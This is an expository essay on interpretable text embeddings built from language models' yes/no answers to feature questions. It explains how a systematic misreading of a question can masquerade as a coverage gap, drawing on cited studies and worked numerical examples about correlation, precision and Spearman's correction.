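# When a language model consistently misreads a feature question: a systematic error that hides a gap in coverage

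## Representing a text by answers to yes/no questions

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can compare, search or group texts by arithmetic. Neural networks produce most embeddings, and the individual numbers in these have no stated meaning. The 212th number may strongly affect a result, yet nobody can say what it measures. Such an embedding is called an *opaque embedding*.

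Question-based representations are meant to describe a text with numbers that people can interpret. A researcher writes a list of yes/no questions, a language model answers each one about the text, and the answers, written as 1 or 0, form a vector. Each question is a *feature question*, and the model that answers it is the *answering model*. The 212th number in the vector is the answer to question 212, which anyone can look up.

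All this assumes that the model answered the question its author intended. Sometimes a model consistently answers a slightly different one. The corresponding entry in the vector then has a sensible label but records a different property, and a researcher who runs the usual checks on the answers will tend to find nothing wrong.

### Building the representation

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, write the representation of a text x under m questions as

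e(x) = [a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₘ(x)],

where aᵢ(x) is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 if it is no. Their example is a sentence reporting a study that found exercise to be good for health. Asked whether the sentence is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research, a model should answer yes, no, yes, and the vector is [1, 0, 1].

The researcher then fits a simple model that takes the vector as input, often a linear one that predicts a quantity y as a weighted sum of the answers, θ₁a₁(x) + … + θₘaₘ(x). Each question is in plain English, so each weight is easy to interpret. The weight θᵢ is how much the prediction rises when the answer to question i is yes rather than no. The researcher chooses the questions and fits the weights to data, leaving the language model unchanged.

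The method in this form goes back to QA-Emb, which *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a general way of making embeddings. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier system, CHiLL (2023), already asked a language model yes/no questions about patients' clinical notes, but needed domain experts to write the questions. In QA-Emb, a language model also writes the questions.

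Its main test was to predict brain activity from the words a person hears. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while an fMRI scanner recorded activity in roughly 100,000 voxels (small regions of the brain) per person. Benara and colleagues used six prompts to generate 674 questions with GPT-4. In some prompts they asked for questions that would classify sentences from a first-person story, in one they asked GPT-4 to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and in one they included sentences from the podcast stories. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, then answered the questions about the ten words leading up to each point in a story, and the researchers averaged the two models' answers. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the brain data from these averages.

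On two stories not used in the fitting, QA-Emb's predictions correlated with the recorded brain activity at 0.116 on average. Correlations this low are common with brain recordings, so the comparisons with other methods matter more than the number itself. QA-Emb did 26% better than Eng1000, an older interpretable baseline whose 985 features record how often words occur together with particular other words. It did 5% better than embeddings from BERT, an early and fairly small neural language model. It did 7% worse than the best embeddings from the larger LLaMA models, a gap of about 0.01 in correlation.

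A selection procedure that drops redundant questions cut the list from 674 to 29, few enough to read in a minute. In one of the three listeners, those 29 reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.141 for the full 674 and 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. The question with the largest weights asks whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief; others ask about dialogue, numerical information or physical sensation. Two of the 29 are nearly the same: one asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location, and the other asks whether it references one.

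This method appeals to neuroscientists because of its weights. The weights for the question about a physical environment or setting were high in brain areas that earlier research had linked to the perception of places. Researchers reading a map of these weights take the question's wording as a description of what each brain area responds to, so the quality of the explanation depends on how well the answers match that wording.

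After the 7% shortfall was reported, some of the same researchers did a follow-up study, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025). They selected 35 questions from a pool of 606 and reported that these beat LLaMA embeddings by 12.0% on average across the original three listeners and five new ones. A signed review in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts that the questions are "on par" with the embeddings but doubts that the result shows more than that. LLaMA clearly did better in one of the original listeners, and in another the advantage of the 35 questions disappeared when the comparison used all voxels rather than a compressed version of the brain data. The LLaMA embeddings also had only ten words of context, which the reviewer calls a handicap.

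*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) also provides some independent, though indirect, evidence. Its system asks four language models to rate words in context from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as color or pleasantness. These ratings predicted activity across the whole brain about as well as the 35 questions did, but less well than embeddings from a LLaMA model. Readable features seem to come close to opaque ones on this task, although the ranking of the best methods depends on the listener and the setup.

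### Newer ways of getting questions and answers

QA-Emb needs a call to a language model for every question about every text. This is manageable for a few dozen hours of stories but impractical for a search engine. Sun and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000.

Their own system, CQG-MBQA, changes how the questions are written and how they are answered. It runs a large collection of texts through an opaque embedding model and sorts the resulting vectors into 5,000 clusters. For each cluster, a language model receives texts from inside it, from neighboring clusters and from further away, and is instructed to write questions whose answer is yes only for the texts inside. A filter then removes near-duplicates and favors questions whose answers separate the clusters well, which leaves 9,614 questions. GPT-4o-mini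 answers each question for only about 1,000 texts. A small classifier for each question is trained to predict those answers from the text's opaque embedding, and the classifiers then replace the language model. They reproduce its answers 96% of the time.

Oda and colleagues extend this method with a hierarchy of questions. Their system sorts the texts into 40 clusters, splits each cluster into five, and repeats the split twice more, generating contrasting questions at every level. The top level has 213 broad questions and the bottom level has 13,914 narrow ones. A separate model that judges whether one statement implies another links each narrow question to a broader one above it, so a person can read one broad question instead of several narrow ones. As before, small models answer the questions from an opaque embedding after training on a language model's answers, here for about 100 texts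 per question.

The small predictor also learns the language model's misreadings, because the model's answers are its only source of information about what a question means. If the language model took "physical sensation" to include grief, the training labels contain that reading, and a better predictor will reproduce it more faithfully. The 96% measures agreement with the language model, so a misread question can score 96% as easily as any other question. The same limit applies to QA-Emb, where Benara and colleagues trained a single small model to replace all the calls and it matched 88.5% of the original answers.

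### Coverage, and the opaque embedding as a yardstick

The *coverage* of a question set is how much of the relevant information in a text is recorded in the answers to the questions. Relevance depends on the use. A question about grammatical complexity adds coverage when predicting activity in the brain's language areas, but probably not when sorting news by topic.

Researchers cannot list all the relevant information in a text and count how much of it the answers contain, so they compare the question set with an opaque embedding on the same task. A strong embedding's performance gives at least a lower bound on how much a program can extract from the text. If the answers perform as well as the embedding, the questions have presumably captured what matters for that task. If they perform worse, the answers are missing information that was available in the text.

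This comparison is unusually clean for CQG-MBQA, which computes its answers from an opaque embedding produced by a model named AnglE. The answers therefore cannot contain anything about the text that the embedding lacks. On seven standard tests of whether similarity between vectors matches people's judgments of similarity between sentences, Sun and colleagues report an average score of 85.9 for AnglE and 77.6 for the answers, so the answers lose some of what the embedding captures.

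Even so, a shortfall in score is only a rough measure of missing coverage. The similarity test weights every question equally, so information may be present in the answers but carry too little weight. In the brain studies the bias may be the opposite, because the reviewer in *Open reviews* suspects that compressing the brain data to 100 components favors a model with few features. More importantly here, the same review notes that replacing the 35 answers with suitable mixtures of themselves would leave the predictions equally good but arbitrarily change the weights and any interpretation of them. Good predictions are evidence that the numbers contain useful information, but much weaker evidence that each number contains the information its label names.

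### Three explanations for a shortfall

When a question set does worse than an opaque embedding, people usually give one of two explanations. The first is that the text has a relevant property that no question on the list covers. Good evidence that this happens comes from Sun and colleagues, who also generated about 10,600 questions in the style of QA-Emb and answered them with the same kind of classifier. The average similarity score was 65.2, against 77.6 for their own, somewhat shorter list, so better questions made a large difference. Adding more questions of the same kind stopped helping at around 3,000, with scores still well below AnglE's, perhaps because the procedure kept missing the same things.

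The other familiar explanation is noise. The right question is on the list, but the answering model sometimes gets it wrong, and the errors blur the signal. Averaging two models' answers did give QA-Emb a small gain: 0.116, where LLaMA-3 alone reached 0.112 to 0.114 depending on the prompt and Mistral 0.105. But scattered errors seem to cost rather little in this setting. When Benara and colleagues swapped in their cheap model, more than one answer in ten changed, and the average correlation went from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain this by the number of questions and text snippets that go into each prediction, which dilutes individual mistakes. (Some of the changed answers may also have been corrections.)

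*Misreading* is a third possibility. Suppose the question about physical sensation from the 29-question list is meant to ask about bodily feelings such as heat, pain or the touch of cloth. This is the *intended question*, or z when it stands for a variable. Suppose also that the answering model answers yes whenever a narrator reports any feeling, including grief and embarrassment. Its answers then track a different question, roughly "does anyone feel anything?", which is the *answered question*, or w. A misreading is a stable difference between w and z. The example is invented but plausible, because "feeling" and "sensation" overlap in ordinary English and the model has only the wording to interpret.

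A misread question has much the same effect as a missing one, because the answers contain no clean record of bodily sensation. An author looking for gaps will overlook the problem because the question is on the list. The error also isn't random noise, since the model would give the same answers if asked again.

Developers of these systems recognize that wrong answers are a problem, but they focus mainly on how many answers are wrong. Singh and colleagues write that inaccurate answers would compromise the interpretability of their models, and they expect the problem to shrink as language models improve. The QA-Emb researchers tested answer accuracy on 54 labeled datasets and found it high on average but poor on some questions. Most of the evidence on whether wrong answers follow a pattern comes from a neighboring field, the use of language models to label texts for research or to judge the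 output of other models. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) describe the language model as a powerful but imperfect measuring instrument and warn that its errors can bias a later statistical analysis even when its accuracy looks high. This warning should carry over to an answering model, which does the same job as their annotator, one question at a time.

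### Two kinds of error and two kinds of quality

Measurement theory distinguishes *random error* from *systematic error*. Random error varies each time the question is asked, and averaging the answers reduces it. A model that says yes to the same borderline sentence six times out of ten has random error. Systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of text, so averaging does not remove it. In SCRIBE, for example, people gave words without context an average rating of 3.23, while the four language models averaged 2.18. Pooling the models did not remove the difference because each of them gave low ratings.

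*Reliability* is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, the ratings of two people would correlate at only 0.40, while the averages of two groups of eight would correlate at 0.84, so the group average is reliable and a single rating is not. *Validity* is how well a measurement records the property it is meant to record. Answers to the question about physical sensation are valid to the extent that they separate texts with bodily sensations from texts without them, regardless of how consistently the model gives the same answers.

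A misreading is a systematic error that damages validity but can leave reliability unchanged. It is worse than the kind of systematic error in the SCRIBE ratings. If every rating is a point too low, a linear model can correct this with a constant. But when a language model misreads a question, its answers are right for some texts and wrong for others, depending on what the texts are about, so a constant can't correct them.

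## How a model comes to answer a different question

The accuracy test behind QA-Emb includes a clear misreading. Each of the 54 datasets that Benara and colleagues used pairs a yes/no question, such as whether a text involves crime or supports feminism, with a collection of texts and the correct answers. Accuracy was lowest on "Is the input about math research?", which looks like one of the easier questions. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and usually contained numbers, mathematical notation and statistical analysis. The models answered yes to most of the texts in the dataset, and their accuracy fell to about 50%.

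A coin toss would also score 50%, but it would get half of the math texts wrong and half of the others. Suppose half of the texts are about math research, as a chance level of 50% implies, and a model answers yes to all of those and to a fraction f of the rest. Its accuracy is then 1 − f/2, which is close to 50% only when f is close to 1. These models got the math texts mostly right and the others mostly wrong, so they seem to be answering a different question, something like "Is this text from a quantitative field?" If a researcher used the question as an entry in an embedding, the entry labeled "math research" would usually be 1 for a chemistry abstract.

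This 2024 result comes from models that are now old: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3 8B and one of OpenAI's GPT models (the preprint names GPT-3.5 in one sentence and GPT-4 in the next). Benara and colleagues attribute the poor scores to difficult tasks and to prompts they had not adapted to each task. They also point out that the texts in this test averaged more than 50 words, and some ran to over 1,000, whereas the brain study used ten words at a time. The best current models might well answer this question correctly, but people who build question-based embeddings tend to use cheap models because they need so many answers. Oda and colleagues, for example, needed well over a million answers for the system they published in November 2026, and got them from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

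### Broader and narrower concepts

The models read "math research" too broadly. The question a model answers, w, is broader than the intended question, z, if every text that should get a yes to z also gets a yes to w, and so do some texts that should get a no to z. All the errors are then false yeses. If w is narrower than z, all the errors are false noes, meaning that the model answers no for some texts that should get a yes.

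*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) contains a likely example of a narrower reading from political science. The paper uses *codebooks*, the documents in which social scientists define their categories for the people who label texts. One codebook sorts violent events in Pakistan into 12 categories. Its assassination category covers attempts by non-state groups to kill a specific person, but also cases in which someone finds a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture, which many people would call a murder. When Mistral-7B chose this category, it was right 90% of the time, but it found only 52% of the events that belonged there. A narrower reading would produce this pattern, although the published scores do not show which events the model missed.

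The same table of scores also shows the opposite pattern. Mistral found 84% of the events that the codebook classes as conventional attacks on government forces, but only 19% of the events it put in that category belonged there. It found only 12% of the guerrilla attacks, a category that includes roadside bombs and suicide attacks. The model seems to have used the label "conventional attack" for most attacks on soldiers and police.

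Many feature questions closely resemble one another. The 29 questions from the brain study include "Does the sentence describe a physical sensation?", "Does the input describe a sensory experience?" and "Does the sentence describe a specific sensation or feeling?" The differences depend on one or two words, so a model that reads "physical sensation" too broadly is in effect answering one of the other questions.

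### Surface cues

A model may also respond to a word or style that usually accompanies the property. Halterman and Keith found an example in news reports of American protests. One report used the word "rally" in its first sentence, and Mistral-7B labeled the event a rally, even though the description clearly fit the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

In this case w is roughly "Does the word 'rally' appear?", which is neither broader nor narrower than z. The model wrongly answers yes when the word appears without the event, and wrongly answers no when a writer describes the event in other words. In most texts the word and the event probably occur together, so most of the answers are right, and a collection may contain few texts for which w and z have different answers.

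Models can also ignore words in the question. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a neural network that answered questions about images. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very", and it gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". They then replaced the subject of each question the network had answered correctly with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet". On average, 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. The network was far weaker than current language models, so this percentage is a poor guide to how often an answering model would do this today. Still, the experiment shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the whole question.

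Vague questions about quality may be especially prone to this kind of substitution. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that when researchers leave a concept underspecified, the model judges by features such as fluency or promotional language instead. This is plausible, but their test is thin. They repeatedly gave a model the same two descriptions of businesses and asked which was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea, or which was better written. The answers about success and about the better idea were almost identical, while the answers about writing differed from both by 12 to 13 percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of failure, but I would expect it from a model that interpreted all three questions correctly, because a bad business can have a well-written description.

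In another, more suggestive experiment, they added a line saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the businesses. This shifted the answers by 12 to 13 points compared with a line naming an unknown backer. The shift would be an error if the question were about the quality of the idea, but it is not clearly one when the question is which business will succeed, since a famous investor may help.

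### Inferences beyond the text

Suppose a narrator says that she waited for an hour in the snow. A model asked whether the sentence describes a physical sensation may answer yes because anyone in that position would feel cold. But the sentence doesn't mention feeling cold, so the model has answered a different question, something like "Would a person in this situation have a physical sensation?"

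The best breakdown of such errors comes from a biomedical paper by Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026). *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* describes a system that tags passages from research papers with the biological processes they refer to. LLaMA-3-8B proposes the concepts, and GPT-4o-mini then checks and filters them. To see what was going wrong, the researchers drew 20 passages at random. Human annotators had tagged these with 37 concepts, and the system had added 104 that did not match. The researchers read the passages and sorted these 104 apparent errors by hand.

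| Category | What happened | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalization | The passage mentions one part or outcome of a process, and the system tags the whole process | 29.8% |
| Inferential overreach | The system adds a logical or causal step that the passage does not contain | 26.9% |
| Missing human tag | The passage supports the concept, but the annotators left it out | 17.3% |
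| Lexical triggering | A keyword such as "testis" leads to an associated concept such as male gonad development | 10.6% |
| Granularity mismatch | The concept is a broader or narrower relative of the right one | 10.6% |
| Semantic scope shift | The concept belongs to a different branch, such as memory instead of learning | 4.8% |

About one in six apparent errors was a gap in the human tags. In 59 of the 86 real errors (about two-thirds), the model went beyond the evidence, either by treating a partial observation as a whole process or by adding a missing step. Keywords and wrong levels of generality accounted for 11 errors each.

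These proportions could easily differ elsewhere. Twenty passages is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues examined only concepts that the system had wrongly added, so they could not have found readings that were too narrow. The system also encouraged inference by keeping concepts that GPT-4o-mini judged plausible given knowledge of the field, even when the passage did not logically require them. A feature question about what a text explicitly states should lead to fewer such errors. But many feature questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a relationship between people?", could be about either what the text states or what a reader can infer from it.

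### Everyday meanings and stipulated definitions

Researchers often give an ordinary word a special definition to suit their project, which philosophers call a *stipulative definition*. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks: ACE, from a program on extracting information from text automatically; ACLED, from a widely used dataset on political violence and protest; CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events; and CCC, from the Crowd Counting Consortium's record of protests in the United States.

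| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "a large number" | Three people | One person, by implication | None |
| Violence by protesters | Counts | Does not count | Counts, as a riot | Counts |
| Gathering in favor of a policy | Not mentioned | Does not count | Diplomatic cooperation | Rally |
| Labor strike | Counts | Does not count | Counts, as a subtype | Not recorded |
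| Online protest | Probably does not count | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |

Which of these definitions is appropriate depends on what the researcher is studying. A researcher who wants to know whether peaceful crowds make it safer for others to express opposition has good reason to leave out riots, while someone studying unrest in general has good reason to include them. Some boundaries are purely practical. CCC, for example, leaves out strikes because it lacks the resources to record them. Halterman and Keith point out that the correct label for a sentence about angry young people smashing the windows of businesses varies by codebook. The feature question "Does the text report a protest?" doesn't specify which definition to use.

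Putting the definition in the prompt may not fix the problem, because a model can still use the everyday meaning. Halterman and Keith tested for this in the earlier study, using the Pakistan codebook, CCC's codebook and a 142-category codebook for party manifestos. Their models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each prompt contained the whole codebook and one text, and the model had to name the category that fit best.

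A feature question requires a yes or no instead of a choice among categories. Halterman and Keith also tried that format, giving the model one category's description at a time, but accuracy did not improve in preliminary runs. They suspect that a model needs the descriptions of neighboring categories to determine where one category ends. Given only the definition of assassination, for example, it may answer yes for a drone strike, which has its own category in the Pakistan codebook. A feature question usually comes without descriptions of neighboring categories.

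The researchers put the models through seven tests of behavior, all on the Pakistan data. Four needed no human labels. These checked whether the models used only permitted category names, whether they could match a definition copied from the codebook to its category, whether they could do the same with the codebook's examples, and whether their answers stayed the same when the categories were reordered. Three of the four models did well on the first three of these tests, but the order of the categories affected all of them. The fourth model, OLMo-7B, did so badly that the researchers dropped it. So the better models could at least find the definitions in a long prompt.

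The other three tests checked whether Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B applied the definitions. In one, the researchers added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. They tried all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. The model should reject the category only when both changes are present, and the models did poorly. The researchers then replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", and in the last test they paired each real name with another category's definition. A model that follows the definitions should still perform well after either change. Both models did worse, which indicates that they had been relying on the names.

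Removing parts of the codebook gave a similar result. Mistral did best with the complete codebook, but without the clarifications and examples, it did better with only the category names than with names and definitions.

Their overall scores were also low. Halterman and Keith report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The better of the two models scored 0.57 on Pakistan and 0.65 on American protests, where always choosing the most common category would score 0.16 and 0.51. On the manifestos, neither model scored above 0.21. The researchers read a sample of Mistral's outputs and judged half of the 24 from Pakistan to be mistakes of meaning or reasoning, along with 26% of the 50 on American protests and 29% of the 62 on manifestos. One manifesto passage called for more spending on education. Mistral labeled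 it welfare, with education in brackets as an alternative, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from welfare, a term that often covers schools in everyday political talk.

When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned the models on about 21,000 human-labeled events from Pakistan, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Mistral and from 0.57 to 0.81 for Llama. On American protests, with about 4,700 examples, each model gained only 0.07, perhaps because the articles are much longer. On the manifestos, Mistral's F1 rose from 0.15 to 0.38.

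It is less clear whether the trained models learned to read definitions. The researchers measured the models' F1 but did not repeat the tests with elephants and swapped names. A model could improve by learning which kinds of events the coders put in each category, without paying any more attention to the codebook. Few people could label enough examples to train a model this way for a large question set. Improvement seemed to level off after about a tenth of the examples, but that was still about 2,000 labeled events for 12 categories, and a question-based embedding may have 10,000 questions.

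Newer and larger models probably follow definitions better, as Halterman and Keith expected. The problem should be most persistent where a project's definition is far from ordinary usage. Without any training, Mistral's F1 was 0.97 for drone assassinations, where the name nearly gives the definition, but 0.02 for government attacks on armed groups.

### Misread, ambiguous and undecided questions

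The fault so far has mostly been the model's, but an unexpected answer can also come from the wording of the question, or from its author not having decided what it meant. For example, a model might answer yes to a question about protests when the text is about a labor strike.

The vector contains a 1 in each of three different cases. If the question explicitly excludes strikes, the model has misread a clear question. If the author had ACLED's definition in mind but wrote only "Does the text report a protest?", the question is ambiguous, and the model has chosen a reasonable but unintended meaning. Both are misreadings, but rewording would be the natural response only to the ambiguous question. If the author never thought about strikes at all, the question is undecided, and nobody can say whether the model got it right because there is no intended answer for this text.

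Halterman and Keith make a similar distinction between errors that come from incomplete definitions and errors in applying a definition. They define an expert annotator as someone who makes no errors of application, and point out that even an expert will produce wrong labels from an incomplete codebook. So a better model won't fix an incomplete definition, and their simulations support this. Their category of incomplete definitions covers both ambiguous and undecided questions. I think it helps to separate the two, because the writer can fix an ambiguous question at once by adding the missing words, but has to make a choice before fixing an undecided one.

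The math-research case is probably a mixture of model error and an ambiguous question. Most people would agree that an ordinary chemistry paper is not math research, so the model is wrong to answer yes for one. A statistics paper full of theorems is harder to place. The question is also only a short description of a dataset that was already labeled, and it doesn't include the criteria its compilers used.

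One way to tell these situations apart is to give people the same instructions as the model. If they agree with the author and the model does not, the model is at fault. The wording is suspect if people disagree with the author or with each other. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to estimate how much error comes from the model and how much from the task's ambiguity. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label texts on four scales from education research, such as how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, and had two graduate students label a sample using the same instructions. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four scales. They estimated that nearly all of the improvement came from fewer model-specific errors, while errors due to ambiguity changed by less than 1%.

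The improvement is good evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes of their own. The apparent stability of the other errors is less convincing, because it partly follows from the formula. If h is the human error rate and m is the model's, Xu and colleagues estimate the part due to the task as hm/(h + m), separately for small and large errors on the scale. With h at 10%, a fall in m from 30% to 20% only moves this estimate from 7.5% to 6.7%. The calculation also uses overall error rates, so it does not check whether the people and the model went wrong on the same texts. (Their terms can mislead too. They call model-specific errors "random", but a misreading can be specific to one model and still be systematic.)

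Human annotators often expose these problems early by asking questions, such as whether strikes count or how many people have to be present. Halterman and Keith argue that such questions used to force researchers to write proper definitions, and that language models "fail silently" by producing plausible labels without them. They do not measure how often this happens, but they give examples from published research, including one of Halterman's own earlier studies, which used a model to judge news reports by the question "Did police fail to act or not intervene?" without defining intervening.

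Question-based embeddings leave even less room for a model to indicate doubt. Oda and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to answer each question in a list with "yes" or "no". In QA-Emb, the answering model needs to produce only one token, the unit of text that a language model generates at each step. Either model might be able to flag an unclear question, but the format gives it no way to do so.

GPT-4 wrote the questions in QA-Emb, so there may be nobody who could clarify a question if the answering model asked what it meant. One of the 29 questions on the short list is "Does the sentence contain a cultural reference?" The procedure has no step where anyone decides whether a brand name, a holiday or a line from a hymn counts, so the answering model in effect decides this separately for each text.

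## How a misread question leaves a gap that looks filled

If whoever wrote a feature question had a definite meaning in mind, we can use a little algebra to work out how much harm a misreading does and why an analyst would probably blame something else for it.

Take one question and one text. Three yes/no values matter, each written as 1 or 0: the answers to the intended and the answered question, z and w, and the answer a that goes into the vector. The model occasionally slips, so a equals w with probability 1 − e and the opposite of w with probability e. The error in the entry then has two parts:

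a − z = (a − w) + (w − z)

The difference a − w is random error, and w − z is the misreading. Someone who reads the question list without checking the answers assumes that w equals z, and so that a differs from z only by a few random errors.

Simple models of measurement error include only the slips. In the simulations by Halterman and Keith, the lasting bias comes from an incomplete codebook, whereas here w can differ from z even if the question is complete and carefully written. The model here also gives every text the same chance of a flip, though real language models probably flip more often on borderline texts.

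### A thousand texts

Suppose a model is asked "Is the text about math research?" but in effect answers "Does this contain quantitative content?", much as the models in the QA-Emb accuracy test seem to have done. The collection below is imaginary, so the results are calculations rather than empirical findings.

| Kind of text | Number | Intended answer (z) | Model's answer (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
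| Math research | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Other quantitative texts | 300 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 600 | No | No |

Without any flips, the model is right about 700 of the 1,000 texts, an accuracy of 70%. It finds every math paper, so its recall is 100%, but only 100 of its 400 yes answers are correct, so its precision is 25%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a model that answered no to everything would score 90% without finding a single math paper.

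The correlation between w and z is a better measure of what the entry records. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the variances are 0.24 for w and 0.09 for z, so the correlation is 0.06/√(0.24 × 0.09), or 0.41. Squaring this shows that w explains one sixth of the variance of z. The other five sixths is the difference between math papers and other papers that also have a 1 in the vector, such as chemistry papers.

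The same calculation works for any reading that is too broad. If a share p of the texts should get a yes and a larger share q does get one, including all the texts that should, the explained share of the variance is

p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

This falls quickly when the property is rare. Suppose 1% of texts are math research and the model answers yes for 5%, including all the math research. Its accuracy is 96%, which most people would accept, yet its answers explain only 19% of the variance. Economists have run into the same problem with machine-made labels. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites work by Battaglia and colleagues in which classifiers with error rates below 1% substantially biased the estimates.

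### Correcting for noise

An analyst who suspects that unreliable answers are weakening a correlation has a standard remedy, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Random error in either variable pulls a correlation toward zero, an effect called *attenuation*. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two variables, Spearman's correction for attenuation is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁r₂).

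Moss (2026) gives an example from psychology in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*. Scores for self-esteem and perseverance correlated at 0.38, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.68. Dividing by √(0.75 × 0.68) raises the correlation to 0.53, so the correction matters when measurements are noisy.

Suppose the model in the math example also has a 2% chance of flipping each answer. On average this changes 20 of the 1,000 answers, 8 from yes to no and 12 from no to yes. The analyst wants to predict whether a library catalog lists each text as math research. The catalog is always right, so the target is z itself, with a reliability of 1. The recorded answers correlate with it at 0.39. The analyst asks the model the question again, finds that the two sets of answers correlate at 0.92, and divides 0.39 by √0.92 to get 0.41.

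As intended, the correction has removed the effect of the 20 flips and returned the correlation between w and z. Voting over repeated answers could at best do the same. Neither method corrects the wrong yes given to the 300 quantitative texts. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* explains that Spearman derived the formula by dividing the observed variation into true variation and measurement noise. When the analyst estimates reliability by asking again, any answer that recurs counts as true variation. The model says yes to the chemistry papers both times, so its misreading counts as true variation.

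The same paper warns that the correction can be very unstable for noisy measures. In one simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. A language model's answers are usually much less noisy, so the correction is small, the result looks plausible, and the analyst has little reason to distrust it.

The correction can make the estimate worse if the target shares the feature's error. Suppose the same model supplies the target by answering "Is this text for specialists?", and formulas in a text push it toward yes on both questions. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (2020) shows how an error shared by two variables adds to or subtracts from their covariance, so it can strengthen or weaken their correlation. Spearman's correction always moves a correlation away from zero, so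 it would further exaggerate one that the shared error had already inflated.

### Looking for the missing question

Suppose predictions from an opaque embedding correlate with the catalog at 0.90, and the math question is the only one on the list that helps. The questions fall short of the embedding by 0.51. The analyst attributes 0.02 of this to unreliable answers and the other 0.49 to properties the list doesn't cover, but all of the 0.49 could come from one misread question.

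An analyst looking for what is missing will see that math research is already on the list, pass over it, and perhaps add questions about style or audience. An automated search might do no better. Benara and colleagues suggest that a language model could summarize the texts with large prediction errors and write new questions about them. In the example, a linear model can only predict about 0.25 for every text with a yes, so the largest errors fall on the 100 math papers. A good summary would be "these are math papers", and the obvious new question is "Does the text present mathematical research?"

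If the model misreads the new question in the same way, its answers are the old ones with different flips. Using both columns averages out some of the flips and raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.40. The analyst may take this tiny gain as a sign that the new question covers something. Alternatively, a filter for near-duplicates, such as the one Sun and colleagues use, may delete the new question because the list already has one like it. (A paraphrase can also succeed by luck. "Does the text prove a theorem?" would probably get a no for most chemistry papers.)

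### When prediction suffers and when it does not

In the catalog example, the target depends on z, and there is a shortfall. The misreading also distorts the fitted weight. If being about math research raises some outcome by β, the average outcome among the 400 texts with a yes is only β/4 higher than among the others, because only a quarter of those 400 are math papers. The fitted weight is 0.25β without flips and 0.24β with them, so a researcher would conclude that math research matters about a quarter as much as it does.

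Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a distortion of this kind in real job advertisements. The study used a 7-billion-parameter language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not, and then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model tended to catch postings that announced remote work at the top of a short text and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. It was roughly answering the question "Does the posting say prominently that the job is remote?", which is narrower than the intended one. It missed 55% of the remote jobs. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, and within groups of similar postings the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught.

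With these labels, the estimated pay gap was about 9%. After a correction based on a sample that readers had checked, it was about 15%. To separate the effect of the number of misses from that of their pattern, Farahat kept the number of misses in each group the same but chose at random which remote jobs to miss, and about two thirds of the bias disappeared. In 200 resamples as large as the original dataset, the usual 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected estimate never contained the corrected value. This is one dataset in a working paper, and the model may have overlooked sentences in long texts rather than used a different concept of remote work. Either way, the errors recur on the same kind of posting, so the effect on the regression is the same.

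The target may instead depend on w. Suppose a brain area responds to numbers and technical notation, whatever the subject. The misread question then predicts its activity well, so the researcher sees no shortfall and reports that the area responds to math research. The weight is the right size but is attributed to the wrong feature. Worse, a model that answered the intended question would predict the activity less well, because its answers would correlate with w at only 0.41. A procedure that keeps the most predictive questions would therefore select the misread version. Someone who improved the answering model could see the score fall and conclude that the old model was better.

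In the remaining case, the target depends on z, but other questions make up for the misreading. Suppose the list also includes "Does the text report measurements?", which the model reads correctly, and the answer is yes for all 300 of the other quantitative texts and no for everything else. Subtracting this answer from the misread one then gives z exactly. A linear model can learn this subtraction by itself, with a weight of +1 on "math research" and −1 on "reports measurements", and if there are no flips it predicts the catalog perfectly.

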